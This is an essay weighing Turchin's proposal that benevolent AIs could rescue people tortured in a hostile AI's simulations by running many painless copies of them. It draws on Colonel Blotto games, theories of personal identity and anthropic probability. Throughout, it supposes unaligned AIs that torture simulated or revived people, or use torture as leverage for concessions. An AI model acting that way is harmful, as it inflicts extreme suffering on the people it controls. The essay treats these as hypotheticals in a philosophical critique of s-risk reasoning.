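Turchin hoped that hostile AIs would give up if they knew they would lose, and suggested that benevolent AIs could also simulate them and punish any that tortured people. He credits the idea to Rolf Nelson. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it to a message Nelson posted in 2007. Nick Bostrom later discussed a version called "anthropic capture". The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that people cannot rely on such tricks to save them from an unaligned AI.

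One of Turchin's commenters objected that hostile AIs could have too many different goals for any single deterrent to work. Punishment might discourage an AI that uses torture to win concessions, if the AI thought it could be inside an enemy's simulation. It is harder to see what would discourage an AI that wants suffering for its own sake, unless stopping would somehow lead to more suffering elsewhere.

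### Concentrating on a few victims

Turchin admits that a hostile AI might succeed by concentrating on a single victim. If it spent all the computing power of a visible universe on one person chosen at random, it could make so many copies of her next moment that they would outnumber the rescuers' copies. The rescuers would know that someone was going to suffer but not whom to protect.

A simple model shows when this would work. Suppose the rescuers make B copies in total and spread them evenly over M possible minds, while the captors make E copies and use them on only K victims. Each victim then has B/M benevolent next moments and E/K hostile ones. The captors have the majority when E/K is greater than B/M, which is the same as

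M/K > B/E.

If benevolent copies outnumbered hostile ones a million to one but were spread evenly over a trillion possible minds, captors who targeted fewer than a million victims would still make most of the copies of each victim.

| Victims chosen | Chance that a victim's next moment is hostile | Average number of victims in pain at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9999% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 |
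| 1 million | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 999,000 |
| 1 trillion (everyone) | 0.0001% | 1 million |

A single victim would get one second of relief every 11.6 days, the reverse of the situation described earlier. A trillion is also far too low an estimate of the number of possible minds. Turchin's brain-sized file could hold any of 2^(10^15) sequences. Most would not describe a mind, but if even a tiny fraction did, a million-to-one advantage would be negligible compared with the number of possible minds.

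Game theorists have studied a similar problem, the *Colonel Blotto game*, for about a century. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, notes that a strong enough commander can hold every battlefield. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, for example, she can put ten on each, so an opponent with nine soldiers cannot win any. To protect a trillion minds this way, the rescuers would need more than a trillion times the captors' resources.

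*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) covers a version in which the defender has to hold every position and the attacker needs to take only one. The attacker's best plan is to choose one target at random and send everything there. To have an even chance of holding all n positions, the defender needs n times the attacker's budget. If the rescuers had a million times the captors' budget and a trillion minds to protect, they would have about a one in two million chance of keeping everyone safe.

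But the captors' best plan depends on how the winner is decided. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), researchers had people play two versions of the game. When the larger force on a battlefield always won, the weaker players gave up some battlefields and fought for the rest. When winning was a matter of chance, both sides divided their resources equally among all the battlefields. On Turchin's account, a person's next moment is a matter of chance, so a captor who wanted as many minds as possible in pain should also spread its copies evenly, as the last column of the table shows. Concentrating the copies makes sense for a captor who wants to keep particular people for a long time.

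Choosing victims at random also creates a problem for the captor. Turchin says that copies in different quantum branches should count in proportion to the probability of their branch. If a hostile AI uses a quantum device to choose one victim from a trillion people, it will choose each of them in some branch, but each of those branches will have only a trillionth of the total weight. Across all branches, everyone has the same share of hostile copies as if the AI had divided its efforts equally. Many hostile AIs choosing independently in different universes would average out in much the same way.

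An AI could avoid this by following a fixed rule that selects the same person in every branch. Other hostile AIs might follow the same rule, but a benevolent AI might also predict it and follow it. As Turchin points out, captors who cannot communicate cannot secretly agree on a victim. If the rescuers had a million times the captors' resources, they could match everything the captors used on the victim with a millionth of their own. With a thousandth, they could reduce her hostile time to less than nine hours a year. Concentrating on one victim is therefore most dangerous when there are few hostile AIs, they do not choose by quantum chance, and the rescuers can't predict their choice.

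### The race for computing power

Every extra copy improves the odds for the side that makes it, so neither side has an obvious stopping point. Turchin expects both sides to turn most of the matter they can reach into computers and run as many minds as possible. He concludes that any conscious being, including an AI, could then be confident that it was living in one of their simulations. He also suggests that minds might count for more if their computers use more energy, which would give both sides a reason to make their computers inefficient.

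At a million to one, each mind spends about 32 seconds a year in pain. Doubling the rescuers' resources would reduce this to 16 seconds, and doubling them again would reduce it to eight. Each doubling would require twice as many additional resources as the one before and spare each mind half as much time in pain.

The energy needed to simulate a single world is uncertain. Vazza (2025) estimates that simulating the Earth down to the smallest scale in known physics would take at least 3 × 10^59 ergs, roughly what 170,000 stars like the Sun would release if their entire mass were converted into energy. His low-resolution Earth would need at least 4.3 × 10^35 ergs, about two minutes of the Sun's output. Even that version includes detail far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and simulating minds and their surroundings might require much less detail.

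*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a published reply to Vazza's paper on whether we live in a simulation, says that Vazza misses the basic premise of Bostrom's argument that we might. Bostrom's simulators need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. If Turchin's AIs could also use rough surroundings, the computing power they needed would depend mainly on the number of minds and copies.

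The race would also use up resources that could support other lives. Besides the happier people the AIs could have created instead, Turchin mentions alien civilizations that would never arise because rescuers had already taken over their part of the universe. In the comments on his proposal, he considers a universe filled with simulations meant to resurrect every ant that ever lived. He suggests that benevolent AIs could prevent this by limiting the resources they use or by letting chance exempt some universes from taking part. If half the rescuers withdrew when the ratio was a million to one in their favor, each mind's hostile time would rise only from about 32 to 63 seconds a year, and half of the resources would be available for something else. At two to one, a similar withdrawal would raise the hostile share from a third to a half.

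Bargaining might take even fewer resources. Benevolent AIs could offer some of their resources to AIs that use torture only to gain an advantage, if those AIs agreed to stop. An AI that wanted only suffering would have little reason to accept. Such deals could also encourage other AIs to make threats, and Treutlein shows that when threats determine what happens if bargaining fails, the resulting compromise can leave an agent worse off than it would be without cooperation.

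## Whether a copy is the same person

The contest over copies matters to the woman in the first computer only if a copy's future would be her own. Otherwise, the rescuers are creating other happy people, and she gains nothing. Most of the leading theories of personal identity imply that a copy in another universe would be a different person, though they disagree about copies made closer to her.

### What the premise says

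Turchin's rule is that a moment O2 follows a moment O1 if O2 remembers O1 as its immediate past, which he writes as memory(O2) = O1. The rule requires no causal link between the two moments.

Turchin summarizes this as "copy equals original", but that can't mean strict identity. After the rescuers' first step, one woman is in pain and 1,000 are not. They are different people, so the woman who existed before that step can't be the same person as all of them. The premise has to be that each of them continues her, in whatever way someone who wakes up tomorrow continues the person who fell asleep tonight.

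When someone remembers an experience, that experience caused the memory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains. If a machine happened to produce someone with a vivid impression of a fire she was never in, she would only seem to remember it. The rescuers' copies also only seem to remember the woman's experiences, because they come from a random generator and would be exactly the same if she had never existed. So the premise is really that a later moment continues an earlier one if it contains what feels like a memory of it, whatever caused that apparent memory.

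In his paper on resurrection, Turchin argues that a copy is probably the same person if there is no soul. He counts a copy as the same person if she couldn't discover from her own experience that she was a copy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a machine that scans a person in one box and builds a perfect duplicate in another. Two people wake up, each convinced of being the original, and neither can find out who is right. Only one of them is right, and their inability to tell which doesn't make them one person.

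Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, makes a similar point about an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but Chalmers would be dead. Turchin also presents only two options, a soul or survival by copying, and leaves out several theories that require neither.

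### Other theories of survival

On the simplest view, *physical continuity*, a person lasts as long as her body does, or as long as enough of her brain survives to keep her alive. Many philosophers who hold this view think that people are animals and that an animal cannot move into a computer.

On the *psychological* view, a person lasts as long as her mental life continues, and nearly all its defenders add a condition about causes. A later person continues you if her beliefs, memories and intentions exist largely because of yours, directly or through a chain of intermediate stages. The philosopher Derek Parfit calls this link relation R in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* and considers how strict the condition should be. It might require the normal cause, which is a continuing brain, or it might allow any reliable cause, such as an accurate scan, or any cause at all.

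Under Robert Nozick's *closest-continuer* theory, you survive as whoever continues you most closely, provided that person is close enough to you. Their characteristics must also grow out of yours, so an accidental lookalike would not qualify.

Finally, there may be no lasting self to survive. Parfit, in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, defends a version of this view and credits the Buddha with holding it first. On this view, a life is a series of thoughts and sensations linked by causal relations, such as the one between an experience and the memory of it. Parfit compares a person to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some people start a club with the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that happened without knowing whether it was the old club or a new one just like it, because there is nothing further to know. He thinks the same is true of a person and a replica.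 He concludes that replication is no worse than ordinary survival, and that ordinary survival amounts to less than most people believe.

### Three cases

In the last column of the table, the woman is still running in the captor's computer while the rescuers make their copies.

| View | One copy, made after the original is gone | One copy, made while the original lives on | 1,000 copies in a universe with no contact |
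| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin's premise | The copy continues her | Both continue her | All 1,001 continue her |
| Physical continuity | She is dead | She is the original | She stays with the captor |
| Relation R, through any reliable cause | The copy continues her | Both continue her | Only the captor's version does |
| Closest continuer | She is the copy | She is the original | She stays with the captor |
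| No lasting self | About as good as ordinary survival | Two series branch from one | Only the captor's version belongs to her series |

Parfit imagines a teletransporter that replaces a man with a copy. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, then sends the record by radio to a machine on Mars, which builds an exact replica. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the cut from that morning's shave. Whether the man has travelled or died depends on whether a radio signal is an acceptable link between him and the replica.

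Chalmers argues that a copy could be the same person, at least in the case of uploading. He returns to the gradual replacement of a brain by electronic parts, this time at 1% a month. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills the person, so the person apparently survives them all. It is then hard to see why the person would die if the replacements took hours or seconds, or happened all at once. Someone who disagrees can say that the person survives because of the intermediate stages, which an instant replacement lacks. Chalmers leans toward thinking he would survive instant uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

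His argument for the opposite conclusion starts from a copy made while the original is alive. Dave's brain is scanned without damage, which leaves two conscious beings, the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. BioDave seems to still be Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave is someone else while BioDave lives, it is odd that destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. A closest-continuer theorist accepts this result, and so must also accept that whether a person survives can depend entirely on what happens to somebody else.

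In Parfit's version, the scanner leaves the man on Earth alive but damages his heart, and he will die within days. He talks to his replica on Mars by video. The replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself, and will feel nothing when the man's heart fails. Most people would say that the man is about to die and that someone very like him will live. Parfit (1987) thinks the man should instead say, "My prospect is about as good as ordinary survival."

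### When one person becomes two

Parfit's reason comes from a case of *fission*, in which one person divides into two. A man's body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two identical brothers. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character, and each believes he is the original man.

Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body. People have survived the loss of one hemisphere, so the man would presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It would be strange if he died because the second transplant also worked. He can't have become just one of the two patients, because nothing favours one over the other. If he is both, the patients could one day meet as strangers and play tennis, and he would be playing himself. Parfit concludes that these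 are only different descriptions of the same outcome, and that no hidden fact makes one of them true. He thinks the best description is that neither patient is the original man, but that this hardly matters, because the man's relation to each patient contains everything that ordinary survival contains.

The operation is probably impossible, but there is some evidence that consciousness can divide. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two hemispheres. In tests afterwards, patients could respond with one hand to visual information that had apparently reached only one hemisphere. Parfit takes this to show that one person can have two separate streams of consciousness, though some philosophers doubt it.

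Other defenders of the psychological view avoid the puzzle by adding that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues her. If copying counts as continuing, a harmless scan would kill her as soon as someone ran the copy. In an example Parfit bases on an objection by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man arrives on Mars by teletransporter and settles in. Scientists on a moon of Jupiter then use the same signal to make a second replica. On this view, the man on Mars ceases to exist when they do, although nobody around him notices any change.

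Turchin believes that copies of everyone already exist elsewhere and that they count as successors even without a causal link. If he also accepted the rule, nobody would survive from one second to the next, because everyone would always have too many successors. He therefore has to let one person have many successors, as Parfit does, and give up strict identity as the thing worth preserving.

### Copies with no connection to her

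Parfit's argument still doesn't show that the woman escapes the captor's computer. In the fission case, each patient has half of the man's brain, and the replica on Mars is made from a scan, but the 1,000 copies in another universe don't derive from her in any way. Chalmers's gradual argument doesn't apply to them either, because every replacement circuit takes over from a part of the same working brain.

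Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that Parfit may be committed to accepting even accidental copies. He says that an unreliable cause of continuity is as good as a reliable one if it works, just as a patient should be content with an unreliable cure that makes her well. The notes object that the patient cares only about getting well, not about whether the treatment cured her. By the same reasoning, continuity with no cause at all should be good enough. In their example, you learn that you will die soon and that somebody exactly like you has been fabricated on Mars by accident, though you never entered a scanner. If resemblance is all that matters, you have no reason to fear your death.

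This result is uncomfortable for Parfit, but Turchin needs it to be true. The comparison with medicine doesn't establish it. A patient who recovers without treatment is the same person before and after, but whether an accidental replica is the same person as the original is the question in dispute. The comparison shows that recovery needs no particular cause, but leaves open whether being the same person requires one.

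### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether someone survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain. Of the 1,016 who answered, 27% accepted or leaned toward survival and 54% accepted or leaned toward death, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the rest gave some other answer. The 1,575 who answered the teletransporter question were more evenly split, with 35% for survival and 40% for death.

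The psychological view was nevertheless the most popular theory of personal identity, at 44%, against 19% for the biological view and 15% for the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology. Uploading may have done worse than teletransportation because some respondents doubted that an emulation would be conscious, but the figures don't show whether this was the reason. Chalmers reports that in an older survey, from 2009, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view chose survival in the teletransporter case, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological one.

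A vote cannot settle the question, and both surveys were about a copy that replaces one original, while Turchin's scheme requires more than that. A philosopher could expect to survive uploading and still think she had no more reason to care about a random copy of herself in another universe than about a stranger.

### Whether the fear and the rescue need the same premise

Turchin finds reassurance whether or not a copy of you is you. If it isn't, a hostile AI cannot bring you back from the dead, and if it is, a benevolent AI can rescue you. If souls exist, he says, then God probably does too, and could prevent the torture. That is not much protection, since people already suffer terribly whether or not they have souls.

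The rest of the claim conflates two fears, that *I* will suffer and that somebody will. A tortured copy is in pain whoever she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which surgeons will move your brain into another person's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays beforehand. Which of you has a selfish reason to pay depends on the theory of identity, but without payment the patient will be in pain under every theory. Likewise, under Sotala and Gloor's definition, whether something is an s-risk depends on how many minds suffer and how badly, not on whether any of them used to be someone else.

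Turchin says that s-risks are also no problem if there is no lasting self, because I would not be the one who suffered. But on that view I won't be the one who has tomorrow's toothache either, and there is still a good reason to see a dentist. Without lasting selves, my future pain becomes more like other people's pain, which is still bad.

Even a purely selfish fear can be justified when rescue by copying is impossible. A hostile AI could seize living people or revive those in cryonic storage. Chalmers thinks it natural to see reactivating a brain as waking someone from a long coma. These victims would have their original brains, so they would still be the same people if identity requires physical continuity, and on that view no number of copies could help them. They might at least die eventually, unless the AI could keep repairing their bodies.

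The psychological view leaves a wider gap between what a hostile AI could do and what rescuers in another universe could do. Chalmers considers rebuilding Einstein from scans, writings and recordings, and expects people who accept ordinary uploading as survival to accept this too. Such records are a causal link to the dead person, so a hostile AI with access to them could bring back someone the rescuers could not.

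| Event | What it requires about identity |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody suffers in a simulation | Nothing |
| A hostile AI torments a living or frozen person | She lasts as long as her brain does |
| A hostile AI torments a dead person rebuilt from records | A copy can continue her if it derives from her |
| A hostile AI torments a dead person produced at random | A copy can continue her with no causal link |
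| A benevolent AI in another universe rescues a captive | The same, and the copies must also give her a way out of a stream that goes on without them |

Turchin's claim holds for the fourth row. If no causal link is needed, the random generator threatens everyone and can also restore everyone. If a causal link is needed, the rescue fails but the first three dangers remain.

Rescue also has a difficulty that resurrection lacks. When an AI resurrects a dead woman, nobody else is continuing her life. A captive already has a next moment, which the captor's computer produces from her present one, and by Turchin's own account of the procedure, the suffering there goes on. That next moment is hers whether or not causal links matter. If they do matter, it is her only next moment and nobody has rescued her; otherwise, the 1,000 painless ones are hers too.

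Parfit's account of fission makes this problem worse for Turchin. Parfit says that dividing is not like dying because the man's relation to each patient contains everything that matters. By the same reasoning, the captive has as much reason to dread the painful branch as she would if it were her only future. If the man left on Earth faced years of torture instead of heart failure, his replica's comfort on Mars would not reduce his suffering. Turchin writes that the copies would "effectively steal her consciousness from her initial location", but on his theory she has no soul or anything else that could move from one computer to another.

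*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a related problem for people who hope to survive in a radically altered form. A revised view of identity may make such survival possible, but it leaves unclear why anyone should want it. The ordinary view explains why they would want to survive, but makes it doubtful that they would. The problem for Turchin is that if identity is loose enough to make the captive the same person as copies in another universe, the woman still in pain also counts as that person.

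### The best reply open to Turchin

Turchin can first limit his claim to his intended audience, people who fear for themselves. Someone who rejects his premise can still think it terrible that an AI might torture a reconstruction of her, but she should see this as a harm to somebody else. The remedy would be to prevent hostile AIs, as it would be for any other victim.

He can then ask why the next moment the captor runs should be hers any more than the one a rescuer runs. Suppose the captor saves her program, switches off the computer, and restarts her a year later on another machine. Nobody would say she had escaped. So neither the particular hardware nor uninterrupted running seems to make the next moment hers. She would notice that it seems to follow from the last one, and the same is true in the rescuers' copies. The copies are therefore her successors in the same sense as the captor's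 version, and she can look forward to relief just as anyone looks forward to their own next moment. The rescuers accept that one successor is still in pain, and they repeat the copying with her.

This reply is serious because nobody could tell from their own experience that a causal link was missing. But the captor's restarted program gets its contents from the saved file, so the example keeps the link that Turchin wants to discard. He still needs a separate argument that the origin of an apparent memory makes no difference. If he had one, the captive would have 1,001 equally genuine successors. Most would be free of pain, but that gives her reason to expect relief only if what she should expect depends on how many successors are in each place.

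## Whether more copies change what a victim should expect

Turchin's case for counting successors begins with a man who is one of 100 copies, each in a box. Ninety-nine of the boxes are red, so he is 99% confident that his is red. His uncertainty is indexical because he could know every physical fact about the experiment, including where each box stands, and still not know which copy he is. His confidence seems reasonable, since 99 of the copies would win if they all bet on red. The captive's question is different because she already knows that she is in pain in the captor's computer and wants to know what she will feel next.

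### Two rules for counting observers

Turchin relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which an observer should reason as if she were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in her world. This leaves the ordinary probability of each possible world unchanged. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) contrasts this assumption with the *self-indication assumption*, under which she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. That makes worlds with more observers like her more probable.

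A puzzle in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) shows how much these rules differ. A fair coin decides how many copies of you wake up. After heads there are 1,000, with 999 in blue rooms and one in a room of another colour. After tails there is just one, in a room of that other colour. Before you open your eyes, self-sampling makes heads and tails equally likely, while self-indication makes heads 1,000 times as likely as tails. If you then see that your room isn't blue, self-sampling makes tails 1,000 times as likely as heads, while self-indication makes them equally likely, so under either rule there is a point at which you are almost certain how a fair coin landed.

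To apply the rules to the captive, suppose each of her successors has an instant in which she can't yet tell whether the pain has stopped. If rescuers are certain to run 1,000 copies, the chance of relief is 1000/1001 under both rules, so Turchin sees no conflict between them. But the rules give very different answers if the rescuers may not exist. If there is only a 1% chance that anyone is running the copies, the chance of relief under self-sampling is just under 1%. Under self-indication, each possible woman is weighted by her chance of existing, so the 1,000 copies count as ten and the captive, who exists in any case, counts as one. That makes the chance of relief 10/11, or 91%, and with a million copies it would be 99.99%.

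The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses with more observers, which critics regard as a defect. Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher* uses it to become nearly certain that the universe contains very many observers, without making any astronomical observations. A captive could use it to become nearly certain of rescue just by supposing that any rescuers would make many copies of her.

### Where she is and where she will be

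There is a widely accepted way to answer the man in the box. The philosopher Adam Elga's argument for it, which *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) examines, concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate him while he sleeps, and both men wake up unable to tell who is the original. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. If *a* is the probability that he is Al when both men wake, and *d* the probability that he is the duplicate, this requires

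0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*d*) = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* and *d* are equal. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) reaches equal odds for physically identical copies by another route. Its premise is that changes elsewhere, which leave everything inside a laboratory as it was, shouldn't alter the odds for the person inside.

Both arguments are about people who already exist and don't know which of them they are. Nobody in Turchin's scheme has to be uncertain in this way, because he moved the copying to the next moment, when each successor can tell at once whether she is in pain. The instant of ignorance supposed above is not part of his scheme.

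Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, describe a woman called Freya who is about to become two people, one in a blue room and one in a green room. An outside observer can describe one Freya before the copying and two afterwards, but no single quantity in that description stands for "the colour Freya will see", so classical physics assigns it no probability. Any probability Freya chose would fit everything an outsider could measure. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, make the same point about a sleeper whose mind someone will scan and run in many slightly different versions. She may badly want to know which version she will wake up as, but she can't work it out from current physics.

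*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) calls it absurd to think that nothing can be said about what such a person should expect. But people who agree that there is an answer disagree about what it is. In *the iless eye*, an online discussion of copying, one writer thinks it uncontroversial that a person has a 50% chance of finding that she is the original. Another is 100% certain of being the original and also 100% certain of being the copy, because both will remember having expected it. By that reasoning, the captive should be certain of both relief and more pain.

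Jones and Müller do show how someone might get from odds about where she is to odds about where she will be. Imagine a great many Freyas, each in her own laboratory with her own fair coin. After heads, a machine turns that Freya into 1,000 people, and after tails it leaves her as one. Among all the women who then wake up, only one in 1,001 is in a laboratory where the coin landed tails. Now suppose that each Freya learns the number of her laboratory before the toss. The number seems irrelevant, so her prediction shouldn't change. But she is now in the same position as a lone woman facing a single coin, who should therefore expect each outcome in proportion to

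chance of the outcome × number of copies who will experience it.

This is the kind of rule Turchin needs, and it follows from two assumptions that seem harmless. But it has the strange consequence that Freya should disagree with a friend in the same laboratory, whom nobody copies, and who knows exactly what Freya knows but gives tails a 50% chance. The argument also starts by assuming what is in dispute, that the number of women who wake after the toss should determine what Freya predicts before it.

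Experience does not settle the matter, because different successors would remember different results. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) compares a person copied into many rooms, each numbered with a ten-digit string of zeros and ones, with a single person whose room number was made by choosing each of those digits at random. The two situations look alike from inside. If an AI copied someone every day and put 999 of every 1,000 successors in comfort, almost all of them would eventually have memories that fit Turchin's odds. But the successor the rescue is meant for, who had stayed with the captor throughout, would remember only failures.

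Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that rationality requires particular odds even for the man in the box. She contrasts him with someone who wakes up without knowing the time. Biological processes determined when that person woke, so the odds can reflect how those processes usually work. But there are just 100 men in 100 boxes, and no process put the man in one box rather than another.

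Bets don't determine the odds either. In one of Adlam's examples, five copies of a woman are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to their numbers. Each must then bet on her own number before learning how much she weighs. If they want the highest average winnings per copy, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five will win. If they think a heavier copy's winnings matter more, they should all bet on 10. Neither choice is a mistake. Adlam concludes that such odds work as a *caring measure*, which records how much someone cares about each copy. On this view, a captive who cares equally about all her successors may act as if relief were 99.9% likely, but she isn't obliged to care equally.

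### The lottery trick

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who runs as software and buys a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. She pauses her program before the draw. If she wins, the computer wakes a trillion copies of her, lets them know they have won, and merges them back into one after ten seconds. If she loses, it wakes her as usual. Weighted by probability, the trillion winning copies outnumber the single loser by 1,000 to one, so she should apparently expect to see that she has won, even though anyone watching from outside would almost always see her lose.

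The rescue needs the same effect, in which copies made in one place change what a person elsewhere should expect to experience, even though they change nothing where she is. Turchin makes the comparison himself and says that his solution requires this "anthropic magic". Yudkowsky looked for a way to avoid it and found a problem with every option.

One option is to accept that more copies change what a victim should expect. The rescue would then work, but so would the hostile version, in which a captor copies contented people and puts the copies in pain. Anyone with a large enough computer could also give herself reason to expect almost any piece of luck by making copies of herself that experience it.

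When Yudkowsky put the problem to him, Bostrom suggested that the lottery player should expect to be a winner five seconds after the draw and a loser 15 seconds after it, when the copies have merged. This breaks an ordinary rule of probability. Everyone who has won after five seconds has still won after 15, so if the chance of having won is 99.9% at five seconds, it should be at least 99.9% at 15. By Bostrom's answer, if rescuers ran one batch of 1,000 copies of the captive and then merged them into a single life, the merging would reduce her chance of relief from 99.9% to 50%, even though no rescued woman had gone back to the captor. The conflict between 1 in 1,024 and 1 in 11 in Turchin's ten-step calculation has the same cause.

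Expectations that are inconsistent over time can also cost money. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* analyzes the lottery using the self-indication assumption and a selfish player who cares about the average welfare of her future copies. Before the draw, she refuses to bet on winning. After the possible copying, but before she sees the result, she would take the same bet. She would therefore pay beforehand to stop her later self from betting, and someone who knew this could profit from her at both stages.

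Yudkowsky's third possibility is that people have no personal future, so he would have no more reason to expect to wake up tomorrow as himself than as Britney Spears. The captive would then have no reason to expect pain or relief for herself, and the rescuers would only be making other people happy. Yudkowsky can't quite believe this, because it seems to imply that a selfish man could jump off a cliff without worrying, since someone else would hit the ground.

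He also considers the possibility that running the same computation twice creates no more experience than running it once. The rescuers' 1,000 identical copies would then count no more than a single copy. But the trick could still work if each copy briefly saw a slightly different scene and then forgot it, since the copies would no longer be identical. Turchin wrote in *Forever and Again* that the number of copies is irrelevant if identity depends only on information. Yet his rescue works only if information alone determines whether a copy continues the captive and the number of copies determines how likely she is to become one. Both claims can be true, but the first doesn't support the second.

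Quantum branching avoids the trilemma. When a branch divides, its parts share its weight, and when they merge, their weights add up to the original. A trillion branches in which she wins would together weigh no more than the one they came from. Yudkowsky doesn't know how to write a similar rule for copies on ordinary computers, but any such rule would probably be bad news for the captive. The rescuers' copies come from a random generator rather than from dividing her, so they would inherit none of her weight.

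The physicist Markus Müller would not count copies at all. In the theory he defends in McQueen and Müller, the actual chances of what happens to you next are those an ideal method of prediction would infer from your present state, so futures that continue its patterns are more likely. He developed the idea partly to deal with *Boltzmann brains*, which are brains with false memories that form for a moment through random motions of matter. However many there are, he thinks you should expect an ordinary next minute. If so, a captive who has been in pain for years should probably expect more pain, however many copies are made. McQueen, his co-author and opponent, objects that it isn't clear what these are probabilities of. They might be the chances of a self moving from one state to another, but when one person divides into two, that self can go to only one of them, leaving the other without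 a self. If there is no such self, nothing moves between states for the probabilities to describe.

### What makes one copy count for more

If copies affect what a victim should expect, each copy needs a weight, or *measure*. In the many-worlds interpretation, the measure of a branch is the square of its amplitude, which matches the ordinary quantum probability. Turchin weights copies by branch, but also takes seriously the possibility that physical size matters, because of Yudkowsky's Ebborians. These imaginary creatures have flat brains and reproduce by splitting into two thinner ones, like a sheet of plywood separating into layers.

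Suppose an Ebborian's brain splits into one sheet with nine-tenths of the thickness and another with one-tenth. Her chance of becoming the thick one is 50% if she counts sheets, but 90% if she counts material. A computer with thick circuits raises the same problem, since someone could in principle slice it into several thinner computers running the same program. It is hard to say whether the thick computer already contains several people or does so only when the slices separate. Yudkowsky similarly asks whether a person running on three processors has three times as much experience.

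The rescue could succeed or fail depending on whether more copies change what a victim should expect. In each row below, 1,000 copies are free of pain and one woman is still with the captor.

| What counts | Example | Her chance of relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of copies | All copies count equally | 99.9% |
| Copies × branch weight | Each copy's branch has a millionth of the weight of the captor's | 0.1% |
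| Size of the computer | The captor's machine is 1,000 times as large as each rescuer's | 50% |
| Number of different experiences | The 1,000 copies are identical and count as one | 50% |

Rescuing people who suffered in the past poses a further difficulty because they had biological brains. Turchin has to assume that a simulated mind has as much measure as a biological one. If the girl who died in the fire had a million times the measure of a simulated copy, 1,000 copies would barely change what she should expect.

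Turchin's multiverse may also be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many captives and infinitely many rescued copies. A simple count then gives no ratio, just as even and odd numbers have no fixed ratio until someone chooses an order in which to count them. Armstrong notes that the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both break down with infinitely many observers. Turchin therefore needs a rule for weighing copies even if they all run on the same kind of computer.

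### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these cases and asks instead what people should do. His main example is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, and after tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking in between. At each waking they offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks how much she should be willing to pay for it.

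If she pays £*x* and wants the largest total gain over all her wakings, she can work out the answer before she goes to sleep. Heads costs her *x*, while tails brings her 1 − *x* twice, so the expected total is

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

She should buy the coupon for anything under 67p. If she cares about the average gain per waking, her expected gain is ½ − *x*, so she should pay no more than 50p. Her values therefore determine whether she acts as if the chance of tails were two-thirds or one-half. A selfish Beauty might choose either limit, depending on which other wakings, if any, she regards as herself.

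In Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory*, agents use only the ordinary probabilities of each possible world. Identical copies know they will all make the same choice, so they pick the one that has the best results when all of them make it. He presents this as a version of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent adopts the plan that would have the best results across every situation it might face, and sticks to it after learning which situation it is in. Under either theory, a victim can decide what to do without assigning a probability to being one copy rather than another.

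Suppose the rescuers score a moment of agony at −100 and a moment without pain or pleasure at zero. Over the captive's next moment, the total is −100 whether they do nothing or run 1,000 painless copies. The copies raise the average from −100 to about −0.1, but only because the total is divided among more people, and the captive feels exactly what she would have felt without them.

If each copy's moment is pleasant and worth +1, the total rises to 900. But the rescuers could get the same gain by creating 1,000 happy people with no connection to the captive. They might still prefer copies of her because she wanted, for example, someone who remembers her children to go back to them, though one copy could do that as well as 1,000. The plan might also discourage captors, or comfort a captive who knew about it, though Turchin says most victims would not know that they were going to be rescued.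 Apart from effects like these, if we judge the rescue by its total result, it adds only new good moments.

Turchin recognizes that these theories may give a different answer from his. He replies that someone in agony has few choices to make, desperately wants her own pain to stop, and lacks the mental energy to be a universal altruist. This explains well why she would ask what she will feel next, but it isn't evidence that her question has an answer.

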